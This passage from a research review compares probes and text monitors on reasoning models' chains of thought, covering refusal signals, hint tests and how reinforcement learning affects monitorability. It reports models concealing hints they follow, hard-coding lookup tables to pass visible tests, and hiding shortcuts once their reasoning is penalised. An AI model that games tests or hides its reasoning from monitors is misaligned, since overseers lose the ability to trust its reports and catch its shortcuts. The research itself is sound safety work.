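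They then compared the standard deviation across all 25 responses to a prompt with the standard deviation across the five responses to a single chain. Suppose a prompt has two chains, and every response to the first scores 0 while every response to the second scores 1. The standard deviation is 0.5 across all the responses but zero within each chain, so the chain accounts for all the variation.

| Model | Average compliance score | Standard deviation for a fixed prompt | Standard deviation for a fixed prompt and chain |
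|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Holding the chain of thought fixed removed about half the variation in refusal in the two distilled models and nearly all of it in GPT-OSS-20B. So in the distilled models, the same chain of thought can still lead to either a refusal or an answer.

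These averages overstate the chain's influence, because chance alone can produce a drop. Suppose 24 of the 25 responses refuse and one complies at random. The standard deviation is 0.20 across all 25 responses, 0.40 within the chain that contains the compliant response, and zero within each of the other four. The average within chains is therefore 0.08, less than half the overall figure, even though the chain had no effect.

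Results on individual prompts are more convincing evidence. On some prompts, some reasoning chains led to refusal and others to compliance, while the five responses to each chain almost always agreed. If every response were a coin flip, all five chains would produce unanimous responses for only about one prompt in a million. Yamaguchi and colleagues found at least 32 prompts close to this pattern in each of the two models they examined further.

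For those prompts, they cut the chain of thought after each sentence and let the model write the rest ten times. The distilled Llama model's outcomes stopped varying early, often after the first sentence, while GPT-OSS-20B's converged gradually over the whole chain.

Small differences in the opening sentence of the reasoning were enough to decide whether the distilled model complied. On a prompt asking for help with identity theft, its average compliance score over 15 runs was 0.98 when the reasoning began by treating the request as something to work out, and 0 when it began by noting that someone was asking about identity theft. The same two openings gave scores of 1.00 and 0.13 in the distilled Qwen model. Both models learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and Yamaguchi and colleagues suspect that they picked up the same associations between openings and outcomes. The study didn't test DeepSeek-R1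 itself.

Much of the research on reasoning models uses distilled models because they are small, public and easy to run. If a distilled model has learned to imitate the form of deliberation without using it to decide, findings about where its refusals come from may not apply to a model trained with reinforcement learning. A probe placed after the first sentence of reasoning could predict refusals well in distilled Llama but miss much of what determines whether GPT-OSS-20B refuses.

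The contrast doesn't show that reinforcement learning was responsible, though. OpenAI also gave GPT-OSS-20B explicit safety training. The model learned to recall safety rules and reason about them in its chain of thought, and a judge that took safety into account provided the rewards. DeepSeek documents no such training for its distilled models. GPT-OSS-20B is also larger and has a different architecture.

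Newer evidence suggests that whether a model refuses is usually determined early in its reasoning, even for GPT-OSS-20B. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) fitted linear probes at the first reasoning token in four models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B). The probes predicted whether the final response would be a refusal with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. A classifier using only that token's text did little or no better than guessing.

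The text of the whole prompt would have been a tougher comparison, because its wording may already indicate which requests a model tends to refuse. The probe also can't distinguish between chains that share a prompt and first token but end differently, because the activation it reads depends only on that prompt and token.

Ri and colleagues then cut chains of thought at various points and sampled eight responses from each. If *q* is the share of refusals among those responses, they measured variation as

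variation = 4*q*(1 − *q*)

This measure of disagreement reaches its maximum of 1 when half the responses refuse, and eight responses decided by coin flips would average 0.875. After only 20% of the reasoning, the average was below 0.2 in every model. For comparison, a value of 0.19 means that 95% of the responses agree.

The two studies used different prompts, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the gradual pattern in GPT-OSS-20B. Ri and colleagues averaged over a broad set, and on most prompts a model nearly always refuses or nearly always complies. Yamaguchi and colleagues selected the few prompts on which some reasoning chains led to refusal and others to compliance. A probe that reads only the prompt could therefore predict most refusals and still fail on borderline requests, where the outcome depends on the reasoning.

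Ri and colleagues fitted probes at 20 points from the start of the user's request to the end of the input. The signal was weak for most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end. This makes sense because a language model reads from left to right, so an activation early in the request can't reflect later words. Averaging over the whole prompt would mix the useful positions with many weak ones.

Visible changes of mind in the reasoning were a poor guide to where the outcome shifted. In 15% to 34% of the chains, the text switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, but 71% to 92% of those switches had no statistically significant effect on the response.

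Ri and colleagues also provide one of the few comparisons of models before and after training, in this case extra safety training on written reasoning. The AUC at the first token fell by about 0.11 on average when other models had written the reasoning, but stayed about the same when the model had written its own. Training on other models' reasoning may therefore make refusal harder to predict at the start, although this was safety training, and most reasoning training consists mainly of mathematics and code.

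### Drops at the start and end of the reasoning

In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly activations point towards refusal at each token in three of DeepSeek's distilled models and in chat models from the same families. For both, they used refusal directions extracted from the chat models. On harmful prompts, the refusal signal was fairly similar in the two kinds of model until the end of the prompt. At the first token the model wrote, the signal stayed strong in the chat models but fell in the distilled ones.

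The gap between the models widened by 189% of the signal's average size in the Llama 8B pair, 100% in the Qwen 14B pair and 20% in the Qwen 7B pair. However, none of the distilled models was built from the chat model in its pair, so the gap doesn't measure what distillation changed.

Some of the drop may come from a difference in the next word. A chat model that is about to refuse writes something like "I'm sorry", while the distilled models began nearly every chain with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when they later refused. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) shows that a refusal probe can closely track the next word. It maps the weights of a late-layer probe on Qwen3-1.7B to tokens, and the top ten are all versions of "as", because the model's refusals of questions it couldn't answer nearly always began with "As of my knowledge cutoff". Yang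 and colleagues averaged over all layers, so this may explain only part of their result.

When Yang and colleagues forced the reasoning to begin with a single safety-related word, the rate of harmful responses fell from 49% to 20% in the distilled Qwen 7B and from 37% to 4% in the distilled Llama. This fits the finding about opening sentences, but it doesn't establish that the missing refusal signal caused the harmful responses, since a different first word changes everything the model writes afterwards.

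Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, found that the refusal signal drops at the end of the reasoning. They trained a linear probe on last-layer activations at the final token of the fixed text that closes the chain of thought. The training data consisted of refusals of harmful prompts from AdvBench and answers to harmless prompts from UltraChat. With 256 examples, the probe reached over 95% accuracy on held-out data and did well on a separate set of harmful prompts.

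Yin and colleagues then applied this probe to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the refusal score on harmful prompts rose to a plateau about as high as in related, well-aligned models, then fell sharply over the last few tokens. They call this fall the refusal cliff. The distilled Qwen 7B and Llama 8B both had one. The well-aligned Phi and Qwen3-Thinking had little or no cliff, and in such models the score sometimes rose towards the end.

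The models with and without a cliff differ in size, family and training as well as in how safely they behave, so we can't tell from comparing them whether distillation, reinforcement learning or a lack of safety training produces the cliff.

It's also doubtful that the probe measures refusal in the middle of the reasoning. All the refusals in its training data followed harmful prompts and all the other responses followed harmless ones, so it could have learned to detect harmful subject matter. It also learned from the position just before the response, where a last-layer probe might mainly detect an upcoming "I'm sorry". High accuracy at the final token doesn't show that the probe is accurate in the middle of a chain, where the next word could be anything.

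The plateau could then mean that the model represents the request as harmful, and the cliff could mean that it is about to comply. This is a weaker claim than saying that the model intended to refuse and then changed course, but it would still help a harm monitor, because the information would be available throughout the reasoning.

A better test would fit a probe at each position, using only harmful prompts, some refused and some answered. Ri and colleagues come closer to this. At each point in the chain, they compared activations from cases that ended in refusal with activations from cases that ended in compliance, using the ratio

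*J* = (distance between the two averages)² / (total variance within the two groups)

In all four models, *J* was high at the first token, fell during the reasoning and recovered at the end, almost the reverse of a plateau followed by a cliff. But Yin and colleagues tracked the level of a score on harmful prompts, while *J* measures the separation between two outcomes. If every harmful prompt scores high in the middle of the reasoning, the level is high but the separation is low.

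A low *J* doesn't prove that a probe would fail. Suppose the two averages are 2 apart along one coordinate and the total variance is 10, so *J* is 2²/10 = 0.4. If the model starts writing about many subjects, variance in unrelated coordinates could raise the total to 40 and lower *J* to 0.1. A probe that used only the original coordinate would work as well as before.

The end of the prompt is the safest place to start monitoring for harm, and a second probe, trained on chain-of-thought tokens, can cover the reasoning. A probe that predicts whether the model will comply probably works best at the end of the reasoning, just before the response, because the outcome may still change until then. If it is trained at that position, it should be used only there unless tests show that it works elsewhere.

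### Which components carry the signal

Yin and colleagues looked for the source of the cliff in the attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. To isolate each head's contribution at the cliff, they set the other heads in its layer to zero and ran the refusal probe on the result. Most heads had little effect on the probe's score, but a few lowered it strongly.

The two distilled models gave harmful responses to about 32% of the prompts in one benchmark and to 19% and 38% in another. Switching off the 3% of attention heads that most lowered the probe's score reduced the rate of harmful responses to below 10%. In an 8B Llama model, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, 3% is about 31 heads. The change in behaviour is important evidence because it doesn't depend on what the probe measures.

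Two other results suggest that these models can recognise harm but fail to act on it. Cutting the reasoning short made the cliff smaller and refusals more common. Fine-tuning on just 700 examples, chosen for having the largest cliffs, reduced harmful responses on the first benchmark from about 32% to 3–5%. Yin and colleagues didn't examine the MLP blocks in the same way, so the heads may be only part of the mechanism.

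In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) tested more directly whether training on reasoning changes which components matter. They trained three versions each of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. The first learned to imitate safe responses, the second learned from responses preceded by reasoning about whether the request was harmful, and the third went through preference tuning.

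They ran each model on matched harmful and harmless prompts, replaced one component's output in the harmful run with its output from the harmless run, and measured how far the model moved from refusing towards complying:

effect = (patched run − harmful run) / (harmless run − harmful run)

Each term is the difference between the model's scores for its most likely refusal token and its most likely compliance token. An effect of 1 means the replacement moved the model all the way to its behaviour on the harmless prompt. A negative effect means the component had been making refusal less likely.

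| Model | Imitation | Imitation with reasoning | Preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | One attention head in layer 30 dominates (−0.33) | The MLP in layer 31 dominates (+0.90) | Spread across MLPs |
| Gemma-2-9B | Similar effects across components | Uneven: MLPs in layers 39 (−0.44) and 37 (+0.25), heads near zero | Similar effects across components |
| Qwen3-8B | Mainly MLPs in late layers | The MLP in layer 31 works against refusal (−0.36) | Mainly MLPs, led by layer 32 (+0.48) |

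After reasoning supervision, a few MLP blocks dominated the effect in all three models. The change was clearest in Gemma, where the other two methods had spread the effect fairly evenly. In Qwen3-8B, MLPs dominated under all three training methods.

Nguyen and colleagues measured the length of the refusal direction at each layer, divided by the average length of that layer's activations. After imitation or preference tuning, this ratio peaked around layers 22 to 30 in Llama and Qwen and then declined in later layers. After reasoning supervision, it rose gradually through the network. Reasoning supervision therefore spread the signal over more layers in these two models, although a few components still accounted for most of the measured effect. In all three families, the refusal directions of the imitation-tuned and preference-tuned versions resembled each other more than either resembled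 the reasoning version's.

Unlike most of the others, this experiment holds the starting model fixed, but it isn't a test of ordinary reasoning training. GPT-4o wrote the added reasoning, which was about safety, and none of the models went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The preference-tuned versions also trained on a different number of prompts. Nguyen and colleagues removed the reasoning block from the Gemma and Qwen outputs to identify refusals, so their results are better evidence of how the models produce an answer than of how they reason towards one.

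The layer with the most influence on refusal may not be the best one to monitor. In the reasoning-trained Gemma model, adding the refusal direction at layers 22 to 26, where it was relatively long, cut the jailbreak success rate from 36% to 17%. Adding it at the layers with the largest patching effects, most of them much later, cut the rate only from 38% to 33%. It is therefore better to choose a probe's layer by its accuracy on held-out examples from the model being monitored.

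A probe on the residual stream reads the components' combined output, so it makes little difference how many of them produce the signal. It matters more whether the same components recognise harm and produce refusals. If a few late heads can suppress refusal while the harm signal remains, a probe for harm can keep working on a model that has stopped refusing.

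## How reasoning training changes what the written reasoning reveals

A monitor that reads the chain of thought can only catch what the model writes down. In some reinforcement learning runs, the written reasoning became more revealing over the first few hundred steps, then levelled off or became less revealing. In others, models learned shortcuts that they almost never mentioned. The result depends on the training data, the difficulty of the problems and whether the reward applies to the reasoning text itself. Most of the evidence comes from planting hints in exam questions, which tests only whether models disclose using them.

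### The hint test and how to score it

Researchers usually don't know why a model chose an answer, so they supply a reason themselves and check whether the model's written reasoning acknowledges it. In the procedure described in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the researcher asks a multiple-choice question, records the answer, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it. A judge model then checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. A chain that gives scientific reasons for C and never mentions the professor fails the test.

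The share of influenced answers with an acknowledgement leaves out false alarms. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, includes them by multiplying two rates:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags, and the true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of other answers that it does not flag. A monitor that flags 80% of influenced answers and leaves 75% of the others unflagged scores 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags half the cases at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

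The more familiar F1 score would be misleading here. As *CoT monitorability* (2026) explains, it depends on how often the model misbehaves, and training can change that. F1 is twice the number of correct detections, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the misses and the false alarms. Suppose the monitor above checks 1,000 answers. If hints influenced 500 of them, it makes 400 correct detections, 100 misses and 125 false alarms, so F1 is 0.78. If hints influenced only 100, the counts are 80, 20 and 225, and F1 falls to 0.40. The g-mean² is 0.60 in both cases.

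A model may also give the hinted answer when the hint did not cause it. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, calculate how much uncertainty this creates. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 60 of 100 runs with the hint and 20 of 100 without it, so the hint accounts for at least 40 of the 60. The monitor flags 30 of the 60. If all 30 flags fall on those 40 answers, the monitor catches 75% of the answers that the hint caused. If 20 of the flags fall on answers the model would have given anyway, it catches only 10 of the 40, or 25%. OpenAI's version of the score uses the higher figure, so it can overstate how well a monitor detects the hint's effect. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, later released a filter that makes the estimates more robust when noise is large relative to the hint's effect.

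### How monitorability changes during a training run

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, ran RLVR on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-4B and measured g-mean² at checkpoints during training. They rewarded only correct answers and the required format, not openness. Different runs used problems in mathematics, code, science or instruction following (satisfying stated constraints). Both models could already write long chains of thought, so the experiment tests the effect of further reinforcement learning on a reasoning model, not the effect of turning an ordinary model into a reasoning one.

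The table shows the average change in g-mean² for the two models on science, code and general-knowledge questions.

| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

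Most of the improvement came early. Xiong and colleagues measured the early gain up to the highest score in the first 300 steps, and the later gain from that peak. But the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, so this method is likely to overstate the early gain and understate the later one.

Some individual results also went in the opposite direction from the averages. When Qwen3-4B trained on science, its reasoning became slightly less monitorable on science questions and much less monitorable on code and on a test of deliberate underperformance. Adding instruction-following data late in training helped both models. Runs with 600 steps on the other three kinds of data followed by 600 steps on instruction following reached peak scores of 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and 0.57 for the distilled model, compared with 0.54 and 0.42 for runs without instruction-following data. These runs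 were longer, but the small late gains in the table suggest that length alone wouldn't explain the difference.

Xiong and colleagues found that becoming more capable didn't reliably make a model easier to monitor. Depending on the model and subject, accuracy and monitorability rose together, moved in opposite directions or had little relation. Instruction-following data made the distilled model easier to monitor but worse at its tasks.

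Training on harder problems and allowing longer responses both reduced monitorability. In 400-step runs on mathematics, the distilled model's average g-mean² was 0.39 after training on easy problems, 0.36 after a mixed set and 0.21 after hard ones. Raising the limit on response length during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered the score from 0.36 to 0.29, though accuracy rose slightly. If larger models behave the same way, long training on hard problems would improve monitorability less than these short runs did, or not at all.

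Xiong and colleagues found two changes that accompanied higher scores and may help explain why a reward for correct answers would make reasoning more open. First, the range of outputs narrowed. On medical questions, the correlation between the randomness of the distilled model's responses and its g-mean² was about −0.82 across checkpoints. Second, in checkpoints with higher scores, both the reasoning and the answer attended more to the prompt, and the answer tended to attend less to the reasoning.

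The hint is in the prompt, so a model that attends more to its prompt may mention the hint more often without relying more on its reasoning. But attention is only weak evidence of reliance. Xiong and colleagues also replaced the conclusion at the end of a chain of thought and checked whether the answer changed to match. Qwen3-4B checkpoints that did better on the hint test generally followed the altered conclusion more often, so that model may have come to rely more on its reasoning. In the distilled model, the relation between the two tests varied by task.

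### The stages of Olmo 3

Dhoot ran the hint test on four of Olmo 3's public checkpoints: the base model and the versions after supervised training, preference tuning and RLVR. The hint was a wrong answer in a block of fake metadata above the question. Each checkpoint answered each of 100 exam questions 20 times. Without the hint, the base model had answered each question correctly in at least two of four attempts.

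The base model followed the hint in about one run in ten and had the highest rate of concealment. That rate was mostly an artefact, because in 85% of the runs counted as concealment the model wrote at great length, often just repeating the question, without engaging with the metadata. Comparing the base and final models directly would therefore overstate any gain in openness from post-training.

Supervised training nearly doubled how often the model followed the hint, but the share of those cases in which it concealed the hint fell to 43%. Its written reasoning often reached the right answer, mentioned that the metadata gave a different one, and then switched to the metadata's answer. Preference tuning raised the concealment rate back above 50%. The model now tended to change a constant, drop a minus sign or reinterpret the question so that the hinted answer seemed to follow. RLVR made the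 model slightly less likely to follow the hint and left the concealment rate about the same.

After RLVR, when the model followed the hint, it often cited another part of the metadata, such as the stated success rate, instead of the answer key. This hides the answer key's influence, but a text monitor could still detect that the model was drawing on the metadata. Dhoot tested one family of models with one kind of hint. A smaller test on graduate-level science questions showed a similar pattern.

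Longer RLVR also made Olmo more likely to write that it might be being tested. Olmo 3 32B Think and Olmo 3.1 32B Think share a base model and training data. The only difference is that Olmo 3.1 had about three more weeks of RLVR, and it writes this about twice as often. The rate also rose during the RLVR run, by about half between steps 50 and 2,300, averaged over five sets of harmful prompts.

Supervised training had raised the rate earlier, probably because the model imitated its training data. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the responses in that data, and 21% of the responses to a sample of safety prompts contained the same suspicion. Preference tuning then lowered the rate, and RLVR raised it again.

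The doubling helps monitoring if the model suspected tests all along and has only started to write it down. If the suspicion itself has become more common, the model may also behave better in tests than in ordinary use. Researchers can't tell which is true from the text alone, but they might be able to with a probe. In the probing study of the Olmo Think models described earlier, the direction for evaluation awareness barely rotated between supervised training and the final model, so a researcher could apply one probe across the RLVR checkpoints. After checking that the probe's scores hadn't shifted for other reasons, they could see whether the internal signal rose along with the written one.

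### Shortcuts that stay out of the text

The reasoning matters most to a monitor when the reward can be earned by cheating. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe an unmentioned shortcut as information that gets from the prompt to the answer without passing through the chain of thought. They require three things of a faithful chain. It should be sufficient, meaning that someone who reads it can predict the answer. It should be necessary, meaning that a change to the chain changes the answer. And it should be complete, meaning that once the chain is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer:

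I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

Here P is the prompt, A is the answer, C is the chain of thought, and I measures how much P reveals about A beyond what C reveals. A hint violates completeness if it changes the answer but never appears in the chain of thought.

In one experiment, a small Gemma model was trained on arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time, so copying the hint would earn about 75% of the reward. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model followed wrong hints more and more often but rarely mentioned them. In another experiment, larger Gemma models were trained to repair faulty programs, with a reward that depended only on tests visible to the model. The models learned to return lookup tables of the expected outputs. They passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones, and their reasoning almost never mentioned the lookup tables.

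Young summarises a similar result from Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. When reinforcement learning taught a model to exploit hints, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Jia and colleagues' third experiment is closest to ordinary reasoning training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics without hints, then tested it with wrong hints. As training went on, the model became less likely to acknowledge the hints it followed.

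This seems to conflict with the early gains that Xiong and colleagues measured after training on mathematics. However, their models already wrote long chains of thought, while Jia and colleagues started from a chat model. The studies also used different measures. The acknowledgement rate covers only answers that follow the hint, while g-mean² also improves when the monitor raises fewer false alarms. In Xiong and colleagues' experiment, mathematics was also the only kind of data that lowered the average score after step 300.

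Models rewarded for their answers can still mention the shortcuts they take. Jia and colleagues kept the same rewards but let only the tokens in the chain of thought contribute directly to the weight updates. In the mathematics experiment, the model then gave some sign of the hint in about 90% of the cases where it followed one, and it did as well as the ordinary model on questions without hints. However, it still followed wrong hints about as often as the ordinary model, and the programming models still wrote lookup tables.

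### When the reward reaches the reasoning

None of the reinforcement learning runs by Xiong and colleagues or Jia and colleagues penalized a model for what it wrote in its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run at Google that did so by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives results from a small training run that did not feed into any production model. During training, shortcut-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the penalty, mentions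 of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

Anyone who tracked only the text would have concluded that shortcuts had become much rarer. The 61% drop overstates how much a monitor lost, since one mention in a chain may be enough for detection. A monitor that caught every mention would have gone from detecting 88.8% of shortcuts to detecting 63.6%. If shortcuts as a whole became 26% more common, the number of hidden ones grew faster than these percentages suggest, from about 11 to 46 for every 100 shortcuts at the start.

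OpenAI has also accidentally graded the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. How much grading reduces monitorability probably depends on how strong the training pressure is and what is penalized.

Some developers deliberately grade a model's written reasoning during training, as DeepSeek did with R1's harmlessness reward. A reward like that could teach a model to leave harmful considerations out of its reasoning while still acting on them. A low rate of alarming text in R1's reasoning is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the same rate in a model whose reasoning nobody graded.

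### What released models write

Young ran the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. In 69.7% of these, a judge model found an acknowledgement of the hint in the reasoning. Young also searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor". The table shows six of the models.

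| Model | Judge finds acknowledgement in the reasoning | Hint words in the reasoning | Hint words in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 81.0% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

Across all 12 models, hint words appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. A monitor without access to the reasoning would miss most of these influences. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) likewise describes monitoring the reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

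The judge checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint, which is a stricter test than searching for hint words. Qwen3.5-27B used hint words in almost every chain but passed the judge's test in only about two-thirds of cases. A mention of the hint could still be enough to trigger a monitor's alarm.

Models most often acknowledged the hints that matter most for safety monitoring. They acknowledged 79.4% of hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key and 77.7% of hints about what the grading program expected. The rate was 53.9% for hints about the professor's opinion and 35.5% for false claims that the model had previously chosen the same answer.

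The absolute rates depend heavily on how the hints are worded. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while Chen and colleagues had reported 39%, and Young attributes part of the difference to using more explicit hints. The survey includes no earlier versions of the 12 models, so it can't show what reasoning training changed. For that comparison, Young cites Feng and colleagues, who tested only one kind of hint and found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts.

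Monitoring can also fail because the chain of thought is unreadable. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then returned to coherent answers. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. Across 14 models, larger models tended to produce less legible reasoning than smaller ones trained the same way, and harder questions made the reasoning less legible.

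The illegible passages may help the model reach correct answers. Cutting off the reasoning at a legibility threshold reduced accuracy by 53%, although this could also have removed readable steps that came later. R1 wrote illegible passages even though its training rewarded keeping to one language. DeepSeek's distilled models may write fewer of them, because they learned from filtered chains of thought. If so, studying the distilled models would make models trained like R1 seem easier to monitor than they are.

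*Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, argues that OpenAI seems to downplay how much monitorability the model has lost. The loss could have causes other than reasoning training.

### Training a model to be easier to monitor

These losses don't have to be permanent. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the output that follows it. The model writes several chains and outputs for the same prompt, and each pair earns

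reward = [log *p*(output | its own chain) − log(average *p*(output | each chain))] / output length

Suppose there are four chains, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others. The average is 0.3, so the part in brackets is log(0.8/0.3), or 0.98. If the reasoning had no effect on the output, all four probabilities would be equal and the reward would be zero.

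The method concentrates on the least informative chains. It also penalises changes in what the model outputs after a given chain, to discourage it from giving ordinary words a private meaning. Training uses no monitor, so the model cannot learn during training to fool a particular one.

One test began with a Qwen2.5-7B model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and hide the cheating from a monitor. The last column is g-mean², calculated from the average rates.

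| Version | Solutions that cheat | Cheating detected | False alarms | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.01 |
| After training with the reward alone | 10.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 0.44 |
| After training with the reward and the penalty | 26.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 0.36 |

The reward alone scores highest on g-mean², but it produces five times as many false alarms as the version with the penalty. A developer might well prefer the version with the penalty when most solutions are honest. That version also produced correct programs 48.6% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the reward alone.

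The method also made a model easier to monitor even though nobody had deliberately made it harder to monitor beforehand. Anwar and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on three sets of harmful requests and tested how well monitors could predict, partway through the reasoning, whether the response would be unsafe. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the true-negative rate, rose by 3 to 11 points for two text monitors and by 3 to 9 points for a linear probe on the activations.

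A model whose written reasoning is easier to read can therefore also have activations that are easier to read. But the probe was tested on each model's own reasoning, so clearer text could explain much of the probe's improvement, as with the fresh probes described earlier.

Fu and colleagues took a more direct approach, training models to state how a hint or an instruction affected them. They tried supervised training on suitable examples, reinforcement learning with a monitor's judgement in the reward, and a method in which a copy of the original model with extra information guides the model being trained, token by token. Three models, three methods and three monitors gave 27 comparisons. The usual score, which assumes the most favourable split between hint-caused and other answers, rose in all 27, and the pessimistic version rose in 26. Gains ranged from almost nothing for one Qwen model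 to about 31 points out of 100 for a Mistral model after reinforcement learning.

In Fu and colleagues' reinforcement learning, a model earns 4 points for following an intervention and saying so, loses 2 for following it silently, and earns nothing for ignoring it. Because some of the interventions ask for deception or deliberately wrong answers, this reward could encourage a model to misbehave openly rather than not at all.

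Both studies weaken the view that reasoning training must gradually make the written reasoning useless. However, Anwar and colleagues mostly repaired losses that researchers had deliberately created, and Fu and colleagues didn't test models that were trying to evade a monitor. It is also unclear whether the gains would survive another long round of reinforcement learning.

### Why faithfulness needs its own evidence

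A model can learn to write more about its hints without its reasoning having any more influence on its answers. Anwar and colleagues measured this influence by looking for passages that changed the probability of the final answer. In GPT-OSS-120B, the share of reasoning chains with at least one such passage rose from 41.9% to at most 45.5% after the new training, a difference well within the margin of error. Activations can also reveal an answer before the text states it, so the model may have effectively settled on its answer before it writes what reads like deliberation.

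Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested faithfulness and monitorability separately. In their first study, distilled DeepSeek and QwQ models looked for security flaws in code. A jury of three OpenAI models then judged whether each analysis was correct, given the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference solution. For the 14B DeepSeek model, the jury was right 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have scored by always choosing "correct". Across the three models tested, the jury caught only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses.

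That failure is weak evidence about whether the reasoning was faithful. Two human experts with the same material agreed moderately well, so the jury apparently lacked the skill to judge the code. Li and colleagues also removed an internal direction associated with identifying a flaw, which changed the 14B model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random directions. This suggests the model's stated concern with flaws has some internal counterpart that affects its answers, but the margin over random directions is small.

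In the second study, a monitor had to tell which answers had changed because of an expert's supposed opinion. It was right in all 22 cases, but it had also been given the correct answer, and a rule that looked only at the model's final answer did equally well. About 73% of the chains mentioned the expert, yet Li and colleagues tried seven times and could not find a specific place in the model that controlled the effect. The perfect score therefore doesn't show that the reasoning was faithful or that the monitor needed it. A researcher would have to compare the monitor with one that sees only the answer to show that the reasoning helps. Showing that the reasoning produced the answer would require changing a step in the chain and checking whether the answer changes.

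## Probes and text monitors compared on the same reasoning

A probe may detect something that a text monitor misses, either because the text leaves it out or because the monitor fails to use what the text contains. Several studies help distinguish these explanations by running both kinds of monitor on the same chains of thought. Probes usually beat language models that read the text, sometimes by a wide margin. But the probes learned from many labelled examples, while the language models had only instructions or a handful of examples. A simple text classifier trained on the same examples as the probes sometimes did just as well.

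### How early the answer can be read

*Reasoning Theater* compares three ways of predicting a reasoning model's final answer from an unfinished chain of thought. The main models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

One method was the attention probe mentioned earlier, which applies a linear classifier to a weighted average of the tokens' activations *xᵢ*:

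pooled activation = *a₁x₁* + *a₂x₂* + … + *aₙxₙ*

The attention probe's learned weights *aᵢ* add up to 1. The probe predicted R1's final answer on MMLU correctly 88% of the time, averaged over all points in R1's reasoning chains. A linear probe was correct 32% of the time, and an attention probe trained on random labels was correct 28% of the time.

The second method, forced answering, cut the chain short and made the model answer immediately. The third used a text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the same unfinished chain and named the option the model seemed likely to choose. It was supposed to answer "N/A" if the text didn't yet point to one.

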